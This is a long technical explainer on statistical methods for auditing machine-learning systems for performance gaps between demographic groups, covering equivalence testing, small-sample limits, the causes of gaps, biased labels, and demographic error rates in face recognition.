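An auditor who finds no statistically significant gap has not shown that the groups are equal. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a small sample can miss a serious violation, while a very large one will make even a trivial gap statistically significant. With 100,000 ill people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant. Huang and Hooker analyzed price quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 showed statistically significant signs of using other information as a stand-in for race, but the effect exceeded the researchers' size threshold at only 16.

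To support a claim of no disparity, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This reverses the burden of proof by assuming that a gap of at least some margin exists, and asking whether the data rule it out. The auditor must choose the margin before seeing the results. The usual method, two one-sided tests, computes:

*T*₁ = (gap + margin) ÷ standard error

*T*₂ = (gap − margin) ÷ standard error

In a large sample, the groups are equivalent at the 5% level if *T*₁ is above 1.645 and *T*₂ is below −1.645. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a simpler version of the same rule, in which the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie inside the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate.

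With a margin of five points, the lesion tool has a *T*₁ of 20 ÷ 10.2 = 1.96, which passes, and a *T*₂ of 10 ÷ 10.2 = 0.98, which does not. The 90% interval runs from −2 to +32 points. The auditor has shown neither equivalence nor a gap. Huang and Hooker label such cases "Insufficient Information" rather than "Pass" or "Fail".

Showing that a gap is small takes more data than finding a large one. If the true sensitivity were 90% in both groups, the auditor would need about 620 ill people in each group for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. Finding that many in group B would mean testing about 3,100 people. A ten-point margin would need about 155 ill people in each group.

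*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own software for approving medical treatment, uses a weaker rule than an equivalence test. The company took a non-significant result to mean no meaningful disparity only if the test had at least 80% power to detect one, and otherwise called the result inconclusive. This is much better than treating every non-significant result as a pass. But a test with 80% power misses a gap of the chosen size 20% of the time, while an equivalence test would wrongly pass such a gap at most 5% of the time. The company also compared its confidence intervals with a tolerance band, which comes closer to an equivalence test.

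### Testing many groups at once

If an auditor compares 125 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about six will appear badly served even if the system works equally well for everyone. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The auditor then reports a gap only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real gap, is below 0.0004. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but the auditor would need about 240 ill people in each group, instead of 100, to detect the lesion tool's 15-point gap.

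The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1 ÷ *m*, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ *m* and so on, where *m* is the number of groups. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first four groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

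*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) combines this procedure with the bootstrap. The auditor sets a limit for tolerable disparity, uses resampling to estimate the uncertainty for each group, and computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the group's disparity is within the limit. In large samples, the guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap and, if the outcome is yes-or-no, also for overlapping groups such as women and women over 60. If the auditor doesn't have a list of groups in advance, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data in two. An algorithm searches the first part for groups with poor results, and the auditor tests only those groups on the second part.

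The statistical test used for each group also matters. Word error rates are often skewed by a few very bad transcripts. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports simulations in which an alternative to the standard t-test detected true violations more often, with a larger advantage when the data were skewed.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

A group of 20 people is easier to assess if the auditor also uses what the other groups show. Shrinkage methods move each group's result towards the average, and move small groups the most. The empirical Bayes version is:

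estimate = average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (group's own result − average)

Here τ, which the method estimates from the data, measures how much true performance varies between groups, and σ is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose the average sensitivity is 88% and true sensitivities have a standard deviation of five points. A group with a measured sensitivity of 75% would have an estimated true sensitivity of about 84% if it had 20 ill people, and about 77% if it had 200.

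Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, also uses the characteristics that groups share. It predicts each group's performance from a common starting value, separate effects for characteristics such as race, age and gender, and an extra effect for each particular combination. Results for older men and for Hispanic women of all ages therefore help to estimate performance for older Hispanic women. The model can also include other factors, such as the length of a recording. It chooses the effects that minimise:

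sum over groups of (predicted − measured)² ÷ σ² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the effects)

If λ is zero, each group keeps its own measured value. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose a value in between by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on US hospital records of diabetes patients, using a model that predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the model's performance on 73,988 admissions as the truth, then drew samples of 5,000 and compared each method's estimates with it. Combining race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Nearly half had fewer than 25 people in the sample, and one sample included only six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately,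 especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower, without missing the true value more often than they should. Empirical Bayes and James-Stein, an older shrinkage method, were about as accurate as structured regression, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

*SureMap* (2024) presents a later shrinkage method that was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes data and on US census data, again with the largest gains for small groups. On speech data, it did about as well as James-Stein. When speech data were extremely scarce, giving every group the overall average worked best, but an auditor can't learn anything about differences between groups from that.

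Structured regression can also test whether a combination of characteristics has an effect beyond the separate effects of each one. On the speech data, race and gender appeared to interact in the analysis of individual snippets, but not in the analysis by speaker. Herlihy and colleagues accepted the second, more cautious result, but added that an interaction might still exist. On the diabetes data, they found no detectable variation in miss rates, but the intervals were so wide that they attributed this to the sample size and did not claim equal performance.

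Shrinkage can hide the groups an auditor is looking for. If the tool really catches only 75% of cancers in a group with 20 ill people, an estimate of 84% would understate the problem. Shrinkage reduces the average error across all groups, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. An auditor who uses shrinkage should also publish the unadjusted results.

### How small a group can be

Every test has a group size below which even the worst possible result would not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for selection rates. Its test compares a group with everyone outside it, using the number of people in each who got a yes and the number who got a no. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses a formula like the simple interval above. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which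 treats all possible rates as equally likely at first, updates those probabilities with the data and simulates thousands of plausible gaps. The test reports a disparity if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero. For the lesion tool's sensitivities, the Bayesian interval just includes zero.

The limits depend on how common a bad result is for everyone:

| Share of everyone who get a no | Result needed to show that a group is worse off |
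|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 people get a no |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35, and no smaller group can show it |

The researchers say that groups too small to reach the limit are in the "no-power zone". The table also shows that a small group can provide evidence of a severe failure when failures are otherwise rare. If the lesion tool missed 10% of cancers overall, and did no worse in a particular group, it would have less than a 1% chance of missing three or more of five cancers in that group. An auditor who saw that result in a group chosen in advance would have good reason to investigate.

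Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest detectable disparity for a given group size the "resolution limit" of fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this idea into a measure called the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. It is 0.8 points for the tool that caught 180 of 200 cancers in one group and 165 of 200 in the other, and zero for the lesion tool. Developers can use a version of this measure during training so that training corrects mainly the disparities that the evidence supports. On a German credit dataset with 500 people for training and 32 groups, almost no disparity was statistically detectable. Without the significance check, the training method adjusted the model for gaps that could have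 been noise, and the model's predictions became about as poor as giving everyone a 50% chance.

### Do significance tests excuse the neglect of small groups?

A significant excess of zero can mean that a system serves a group well, or that the auditor tested too few of its members. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, and its training method then leaves the disparity uncorrected. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that some methods effectively set a lower standard for small groups. One such method multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit on the result is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, however badly the system serves it. This violates what the paper calls "minimal justice",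 the principle that the standard must not be lower for groups that already face disadvantage.

Significance tests can have a similar effect, depending on who has to prove what. Himmelreich and colleagues compare an optimist, who assumes that a system is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes the opposite. Both take a one-sided limit for each group:

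optimist: *p* + 1.64 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

pessimist: *p* − 1.64 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The optimist and the pessimist then each report the lowest group's value. For the lesion tool, that is group B's in both cases, 91% for the optimist and 59% for the pessimist. So we can't rule out that the tool catches 91% of cancers in every group, but we can be confident only that it catches at least 59%.

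The optimist's rule gives a company a reason to test fewer people in B, because a smaller sample widens the interval and raises the score. Himmelreich and colleagues checked for this incentive by training models on growing portions of benchmark datasets. Both scores tended to rise as the data grew, which suggests that companies usually benefit from collecting more data even under the optimist's rule. But the models also learned from the additional data. A company that only enlarged its test set would not improve its model, and its score could fall.

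The pessimist's rule gives the company a reason to recruit more people from small groups, and it suits a cancer test better because people could die if a failure goes undetected. The rule becomes impractical when there are too many groups. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example in which a handful of characteristics produces 2,592 combinations. Some of these groups would have only one or two members in any affordable test set, so every system would fail. The developer can reasonably bear the burden of proof for a short list of groups chosen in advance.

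For the remaining groups, it is best to report the result as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data, combine similar groups or look for other evidence in how the developer built the system. *Qistas* has a similar rule in its software, which labels any part of the test with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts "insufficient sample" and reports a confidence interval but no significance test. This rule prevents a company from reporting an untested group as a pass, but it does not require anyone to test that group later.

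## Finding out why a gap exists and whether it is unfair

If a larger test confirms that the lesion tool misses more cancers in group B than in group A, the developer needs to know why. Training the tool on more photographs of group B will help if it was trained on too few, but not if the clinic's camera is causing the gap. The cause also matters to people who think a gap is unfair only if someone could have avoided it.

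### How much of a gap more data would close

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

error rate = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias, in this technical sense, is the extra error of a model that is too rigid to fit the group's pattern, however much data it learns from. Variance is the extra error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample, and it tends to be larger when the sample is small. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

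To see how much more data would help, a developer can train the model on samples of different sizes and plot each group's error rate. These learning curves usually follow a simple formula, where *n* is the number of training cases from the group:

error rate = α × *n*^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grow. The second, δ, is a floor made up of noise and bias. Suppose the lesion tool learned from 400 photographs of cancers in B and misses 25% of B's cancers. Both of these invented curves fit that result:

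| Training photographs from B | Miss rate if the floor is 5% | Miss rate if the floor is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 30% |
| 400 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 6,400 | 10% | 21.3% |

A developer who has only 400 photographs can train a version on 100 of them. If that version's miss rate is near 45%, this would suggest that collecting more photographs is worthwhile, while a rate near 30% would suggest that it isn't. Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that the formula fitted well in tests on incomes, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, but they warn that the floor is hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

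If the error floor is high, the developer can try a more flexible model or a separate model for B. If neither helps, noise is the likely cause. When noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their error rates unless it gets new information or predicts less accurately than it could.

### Six causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Sign | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
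| Too little training data | The group's errors fall steeply as its training data grow | Learning curve for each group |
| Poor input quality | Errors rise with blur or background noise in every group | Record the same cases again with better equipment |
| Inputs that carry less information | Errors stay high in a model trained on plenty of data from that group, even with clean inputs | Add a different kind of measurement |
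| Wrong or biased labels | Error rates change when experts recheck the "correct" answers | Score the system against a more reliable label |
| More hard cases | The system does equally well for both groups within each type of case | Reweight the groups to the same mix of cases |
| Different base rate | Precision differs, but sensitivity and false positive rate do not | Reweight the groups to the same share of true "yes" cases |

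A gap can have several causes at once, and some signs of them are easy to misread. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) discusses chest X-ray classifiers that Larrazabal and colleagues trained on data with different proportions of men and women. The classifiers did better on each sex when more of the training data came from that sex, which points to too little data as a cause. But for some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, even a classifier trained only on women did worse on women than on men, and the gap was wider when the training data were half women and half men.

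Balanced training data do not guarantee equal performance. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that differences in the complexity of groups' data can cause gaps on their own. More data from one group can even help the other. When Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women in a set of brain scans of fixed size, their Alzheimer's classifier improved slightly for both sexes. One possible reason is that the women's scans were less noisy, so the model learned more from each.

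*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) cites newer experiments on two widely used X-ray collections, which suggest that the X-ray gaps come from peculiarities of the datasets and not from anatomy. Anatomy could matter because breast tissue can obscure the lungs, so the images may carry less information about women. Training on women alone rules out a shortage of women in the data as the cause, but not worse labels for women or more hard cases among them.

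Poor input quality can cause a gap even when it is equally poor for everyone, so comparing the quality of each group's measurements won't always reveal the cause. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that when a measurement is noisy, a model learns to give it less weight and to predict closer to the overall average, which is a bad guess for a group far from that average. Suppose the true values average 40 in group A and 60 in group B, and A makes up 90% of the population. The overall average is 42. If the model moves every prediction a fifth of the way towards 42, it will overestimate A by 0.4 on average and underestimate B by 3.6.

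Better equipment can't close a gap caused by leaving out an input that matters. Petersen and colleagues give the example of hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and affect many diagnoses. A tool without hormone measurements may be worse at diagnosing women, however accurate its other inputs are. To find out what to measure, Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest grouping similar cases and looking for the clusters where the gap is largest.

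Label errors can create a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a tool is right about 90% of people in both groups, but a random 2% of the recorded answers are wrong in A and 15% in B. The measured accuracy will be:

group A: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4%

group B: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%

Systematic label errors are worse, because the model learns them. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines cases where doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk, and the records count untested patients as healthy. In its simulations, this led to performance gaps when the groups also differed in their underlying patterns of risk. If the test set contains the same errors, an auditor can't detect them from the data alone, so someone has to obtain better labels for at least a sample. Better labels can also help to reduce the gap. Petersen and colleagues cite dermatology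 researchers who greatly reduced performance differences between skin colours by training models further on images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.

### Reweighting for the mix of cases

Suppose a system is 95% accurate on easy cases and 70% accurate on hard ones, whichever group they come from. In group A, 80% of cases are easy, and in group B, 40% are:

group A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

group B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

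To remove the effect of case mix, the auditor weights B's cases to match A's mix. Each easy case in B counts as 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 cases, and each hard case as 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = ⅓ of a case. B's accuracy becomes 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, and the gap disappears. In speech recognition, an auditor can get the same effect by having everyone read the same phrases.

The lesion tool is less tidy. As the earlier breakdown by camera showed, 80 of A's 90 cancers came from specialist cameras, compared with 10 of B's 20. With A's mix of cameras, B's sensitivity would be:

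(80 ÷ 90) × 90% + (10 ÷ 90) × 60% = 86.7%

This leaves a gap of 3.3 points out of the original 15. If the auditor instead gives A the same mix as B, A's sensitivity falls to 81.3% and the remaining gap is 6.3 points. The answers differ because B's disadvantage is larger on phone photographs, which are more common in B. Both answers are valid, so it is best to report both. They are also very uncertain, since B has only ten cancers for each type of camera.

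The auditor must define "hard" cases without looking at the system's mistakes. If the hard cases were those the system got wrong, reweighting the groups to have equal shares of them would remove any gap. The categories also need to be fine enough to show why a gap exists. Petersen and colleagues describe a model that does badly on elderly patients. If more of the women than the men are elderly, the model will appear to do worse on women, and only a breakdown by age will show why.

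### Why the best possible predictor performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues generalise this idea. They ask which kinds of difference between groups lead to unequal performance, and what an auditor has to hold constant to explain it. They describe four simple kinds, or "shifts", and combinations of them. The last column below applies to a tool that does not use group membership as an input:

| Shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What explains the gap |
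|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, such as age | The risk for people with the same inputs | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same inputs | The inputs | Neither the inputs nor the true answer |
| Label shift | The base rate | How ill people and healthy people look | The true answer |
| Presentation shift | How ill people or healthy people look | The base rate | Neither the inputs nor the true answer |

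Covariate and outcome shift apply when a tool predicts an effect from its causes, such as heart disease from age and smoking. An outcome shift occurs when something the tool doesn't record, such as pollution, raises the risk in one group. Label and presentation shift apply when a tool predicts a cause from its effects, such as cancer from a photograph of the lesion it produced. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) notes that presentation shift is also called manifestation shift, and that one diagnosis often covers several distinct forms of a disease.

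In none of these settings does the best possible predictor have to perform equally well for both groups. An example with covariate shift shows why. Imagine software that knows the exact risk of every lesion. There are only two types of lesion, with cancer risks of 80% and 20% in both groups, and the software flags the first type:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk lesions | 50 | 20 |
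| Low-risk lesions | 50 | 80 |
| Cancers | 40 + 10 = 50 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| Cancers flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

An auditor would find a 30-point gap in sensitivity, although the software makes the best possible use of its inputs and treats identical lesions identically. More training data would not narrow the gap. It exists because half of B's cancers, but only a fifth of A's, are in lesions that look harmless.

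Real inputs are more complicated than two types of lesion, so Pfohl and colleagues use a weighted evaluation:

1. Choose what to hold constant: the inputs, the true answer or the system's score.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from that information, each person's probability of belonging to the group.
3. Compute the system's performance on the whole test set, weighting each person by that probability. The weighted test set now has the group's mix.
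4. Subtract this figure from the group's actual performance, and use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the difference.

With 100 people in each group of the easy-and-hard example, an easy case has a 40 ÷ 120 = ⅓ chance of coming from B, and a hard case has a 60 ÷ 80 = ¾ chance. Weighting each case by that chance makes the 120 easy cases count as 40 and the 80 hard cases as 60, so the weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. This equals B's actual accuracy, so the mix of cases explains the gap. These weights are probabilities, so they can't exceed one. When an auditor instead reweights one group to match another directly, a few unusual people can receive enormous weights and dominate the result.

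This also tests conditional independence, meaning whether knowing someone's group adds information once we know something else about them. If the auditor holds the inputs constant and the tool doesn't use group membership, a nonzero difference means that people with the same inputs have different risks in different groups. If the auditor holds the score constant, a nonzero difference means that the same score implies a different risk in each group.

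Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on simulated data from seven settings, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases in each. The results generally matched the theory. Holding the inputs constant explained the gap only under covariate shift, or when the groups' inputs hardly overlapped. Holding the true answer constant explained it only under label shift, for tools that did not use group membership. Using group membership as an input generally improved predictions in the other settings.

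They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. An auditor of the insurance model would therefore have reason to look for missing inputs. These results can't confirm that the method finds the right cause, because nobody knows the true causal structure of the census data.

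### When the weighted evaluation misleads

The method can hide a gap caused by poor training. Suppose the lesion tool fails on dark skin in both groups because the developer collected too few photographs of it, and dark skin is more common in B. Holding skin tone constant would make the gap disappear, even though the developer could have prevented it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate poor fit from unavoidable error, so it needs to be used alongside the learning curve.

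Another difficulty arises when the inputs reveal a person's group, as chest X-rays do for sex. The second model in the procedure then gives members of the group a weight near one and everyone else a weight near zero, so the auditor compares the group with itself and finds no difference, whatever caused the gap. For images, holding a few recorded characteristics constant, such as the camera or the stage of disease, is safer than holding the whole image constant.

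Selection bias is harder to deal with. It occurs when the people in the data differ systematically from those who will use the system, and its effect depends on what determines who gets into the data:

- If selection depends only on inputs or group membership, a model that predicts as well as possible for each group in the data will also give correct risks in the full population.
- If it depends only on the true answer, the risks will be wrong, but a given score can still mean the same thing in each group.
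- If it depends on the true answer together with group membership or inputs, the risks may be wrong by different amounts in different groups.

One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations had the last kind of selection. The data included 80% of the "no" cases from both groups, but half of the "yes" cases from one group and only a quarter from the other. For people with a true risk of 20%, the share of "yes" cases in such data would be:

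first group: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.5%

second group: (0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 7.2%

A model that learned these figures would look well calibrated on a test set selected in the same way, but it would understate the second group's risk by a factor of almost three. Statistical tests on the selected data can't reveal this error. The auditor needs outside information on who is missing from it, for example from a disease registry.

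### Equal results from a skewed label

A system can also pass an audit because it predicts the wrong thing. The best-known case is software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital. The software, which did not use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

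The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The score therefore understated Black patients' needs even though it predicted cost accurately. If the software had selected equally sick patients from both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those it selected, up from 17.7%.

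Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same inputs but with different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
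| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a much smaller effect on the other two columns. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same scores fell by 84%.

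Bellibatlu and colleagues write that standard parity checks could not have flagged this software, and recommend comparing predictions with an independent measure of need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a target. That is true of checks that treat cost as the correct answer. But once Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness, they found the problem with an ordinary comparison of groups at the same score. Their measure may underestimate illness in Black patients, because people with poor access to care are less likely to have a diagnosis on record. They also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, which supported the same conclusion.

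The same thing could happen with the lesion tool. Suppose a new version catches 18 of 20 recorded cancers in B, matching its 90% sensitivity in A. If doctors in B's clinics had failed to biopsy another ten cancers, and the tool had classified all ten as benign, its true sensitivity in B would be 18 ÷ 30 = 60%.

### Is a gap still unfair if the cases are harder?

Some researchers hold that an error wrongs people only if someone could have avoided it. Ferrara distinguishes unjustifiable bias from disparities explained by legitimate, task-relevant features, and warns that correcting the second kind as if it were unfair can make a system less useful. Pfohl and colleagues call equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness when the data are representative but reflect disparities in the world. On this view, the software that estimated every lesion's risk exactly would be fair despite its 30-point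 gap. To equalise sensitivity, its developer would have to miss more cancers in A or flag more harmless lesions in B. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) concludes that developers should aim for the best performance in each group rather than for equality.

Other people judge a gap by its effects. Fairlearn's definition is based only on harm, so the difficulty of a group's cases doesn't excuse a gap, because a patient whose cancer is hard to classify still needs a working test. Petersen and colleagues say that near-equal performance should be the "aspirational goal", and that none of the causes they discuss makes a gap impossible to repair. They reject closing a gap by making the system worse for the better-served group. If the task is harder for one group, they want developers to collect better data or find new measurements. Neither Fairlearn nor Petersen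 and colleagues say that developers must close every gap regardless of cost. Such a requirement would be hard to defend if the same money could prevent more harm elsewhere.

Explanations of a gap, like measures of regret, depend heavily on what one takes as given. Chen, Johansson and Sontag define noise relative to the available inputs, which someone chose. The X-ray gap is another reason for caution, because anatomy seemed a good explanation until researchers looked more closely at the datasets.

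The second view is more useful for deciding whether a system is good enough to use, and the first is more useful for deciding who is to blame and what to repair. A developer who says that a gap is unavoidable should have to show that the learning curve is flat, that the labels are reliable and that they have seriously tried to find better inputs. The lesion tool's developer could not yet say this, because cameras account for most of the measured gap and the clinics can replace them. If the clinics photographed everyone in group B with specialist cameras and the tool's sensitivity on such photographs stayed at 90%, it would catch 18 of the group's 20 cancers instead of 15.

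## Auditing face recognition

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, whereas the software tested in *Gender Shades* labels a person's gender. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people widely cite studies of gender labelling as evidence against recognition software. An audit of recognition has to measure two kinds of error, and the gap between groups can be small for one and very large for the other.

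### Matching, searching and the threshold

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists to get a similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. In one-to-one matching, it compares a person with a single photograph, for example to unlock a phone. In one-to-many search, it compares one photograph, called the probe, with a database.

| Use | Wrong match | Missed match |
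|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | False match: it accepts a different person | False non-match: it rejects the right person |
| One-to-many | False positive: it returns someone although the person in the probe is not in the database | False negative: it fails to return the right person, who is in the database |

If a passport gate wrongly rejects a traveller, they can usually try again. A false positive at the gate lets an impostor through, and one in a police search can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

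Most systems use the same threshold for everyone, although scores may be higher in some groups. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it. If group B's curve has the same shape but is one standard deviation higher, about 135 pairs in 100,000 will exceed it, more than 40 times as many. A moderate shift in scores has a large effect because only the extreme end of the curve reaches the threshold.

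Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for comparing groups at the same false match rate instead of the same threshold. Matching the rates means giving each group its own threshold, which real systems rarely do, and hides the difference in false match rates between groups.

### How errors grow with the database

If a search consists of *N* separate comparisons, each with the same small chance *f* of a false match, then:

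chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The table applies this to two invented groups, one with ten times the false match rate of the other:

| Photographs in the database | *f* = 1 in 100 million | *f* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 180,000 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 19 million | 17% | 85% |

An error rate that looks negligible for unlocking a phone can therefore be very serious in a national database. The ratio between the groups falls from ten to five in the last row, but only because the second group's rate can't exceed 100%.

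The formula assumes that all comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match. In practice, people mostly resemble others of their own sex, age and ethnicity, so the number of similar people in the database matters more than its total size. Some search algorithms also skip many comparisons to save time, and some may use the database to reduce differences between groups. *FRTE Demographics*, the current results page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the formula does not apply to algorithms that search by any method other than *N* one-to-one comparisons. Auditors have to test those algorithms with real searches.

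Investigators sometimes use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns innocent people, so the false positive rate is 100% for all groups. The outcome then depends on how well staff compare faces, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that many people do it poorly.

### NIST's 2019 study

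In a study for NIST, Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other photographs they used country of birth as a proxy for race. They limited that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where the proxy was reasonable.

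False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data influenced the pattern. False positives were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults.

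Some highly accurate search algorithms, however, showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The range across the 189 algorithms is therefore a poor guide to any particular one, and Grother and colleagues advise organisations to test the algorithm they use on their own photographs.

### NIST's current measures and why they can disagree

NIST now publishes a table of one-to-one results for each algorithm. It sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, and then measures the rate for combinations of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Both people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. This makes the test harder than comparing random strangers, because software can easily tell an elderly man from a young woman.

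The table gives each algorithm's best and worst group rates and several summaries of the spread. To see how these work, take two invented algorithms, each tested on four groups. Rates are false matches per 100,000 comparisons:

| Measure | Algorithm P | Algorithm Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in the four groups | 0.3, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 2, 2, 2, 6 |
| Average rate | 3 | 3 |
| Worst ÷ best | 13 | 3 |
| Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | 1.3 | 2.0 |
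| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The geometric mean multiplies the four rates and takes the fourth root, so one very high rate affects it less than it affects the ordinary average. The Gini coefficient here is the average difference between groups divided by the mean, as NIST describes it. The more common formula halves this value.

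Q looks fairer by the worst-to-best ratio and the average distance from the geometric mean, but P looks fairer by the other three measures. P has a high worst-to-best ratio because it serves one group exceptionally well, while Q serves one group unusually badly. A certifier who wanted to protect the worst-served group would choose P, because its worst rate is 3.9 and Q's is 6.

Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research by Fime and academic partners showing that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. If a fairness certificate is based on one summary measure, the choice of measure can determine whether a company's product passes. Certifiers should choose the measure before testing and also publish the rates for each group.

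### Why photo quality mainly affects missed matches

Face recognition software misses a match when two photographs of the same person look too different. According to NIST, poor photography can cause this more often in some groups, either because the lighting or exposure suits one skin tone better than another, or because the operator doesn't adjust the camera for very tall or short people and photographs their faces at an angle.

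The 2019 study shows that an auditor who used only mugshots would have reached the wrong conclusion about which groups had the most false negatives at the border. In mugshots, which police took with a setup standardised to work well for all races, Asian people and American Indians had more false negatives than white and African American people. In the lower-quality border photographs, false negatives were generally highest among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, particularly older people.

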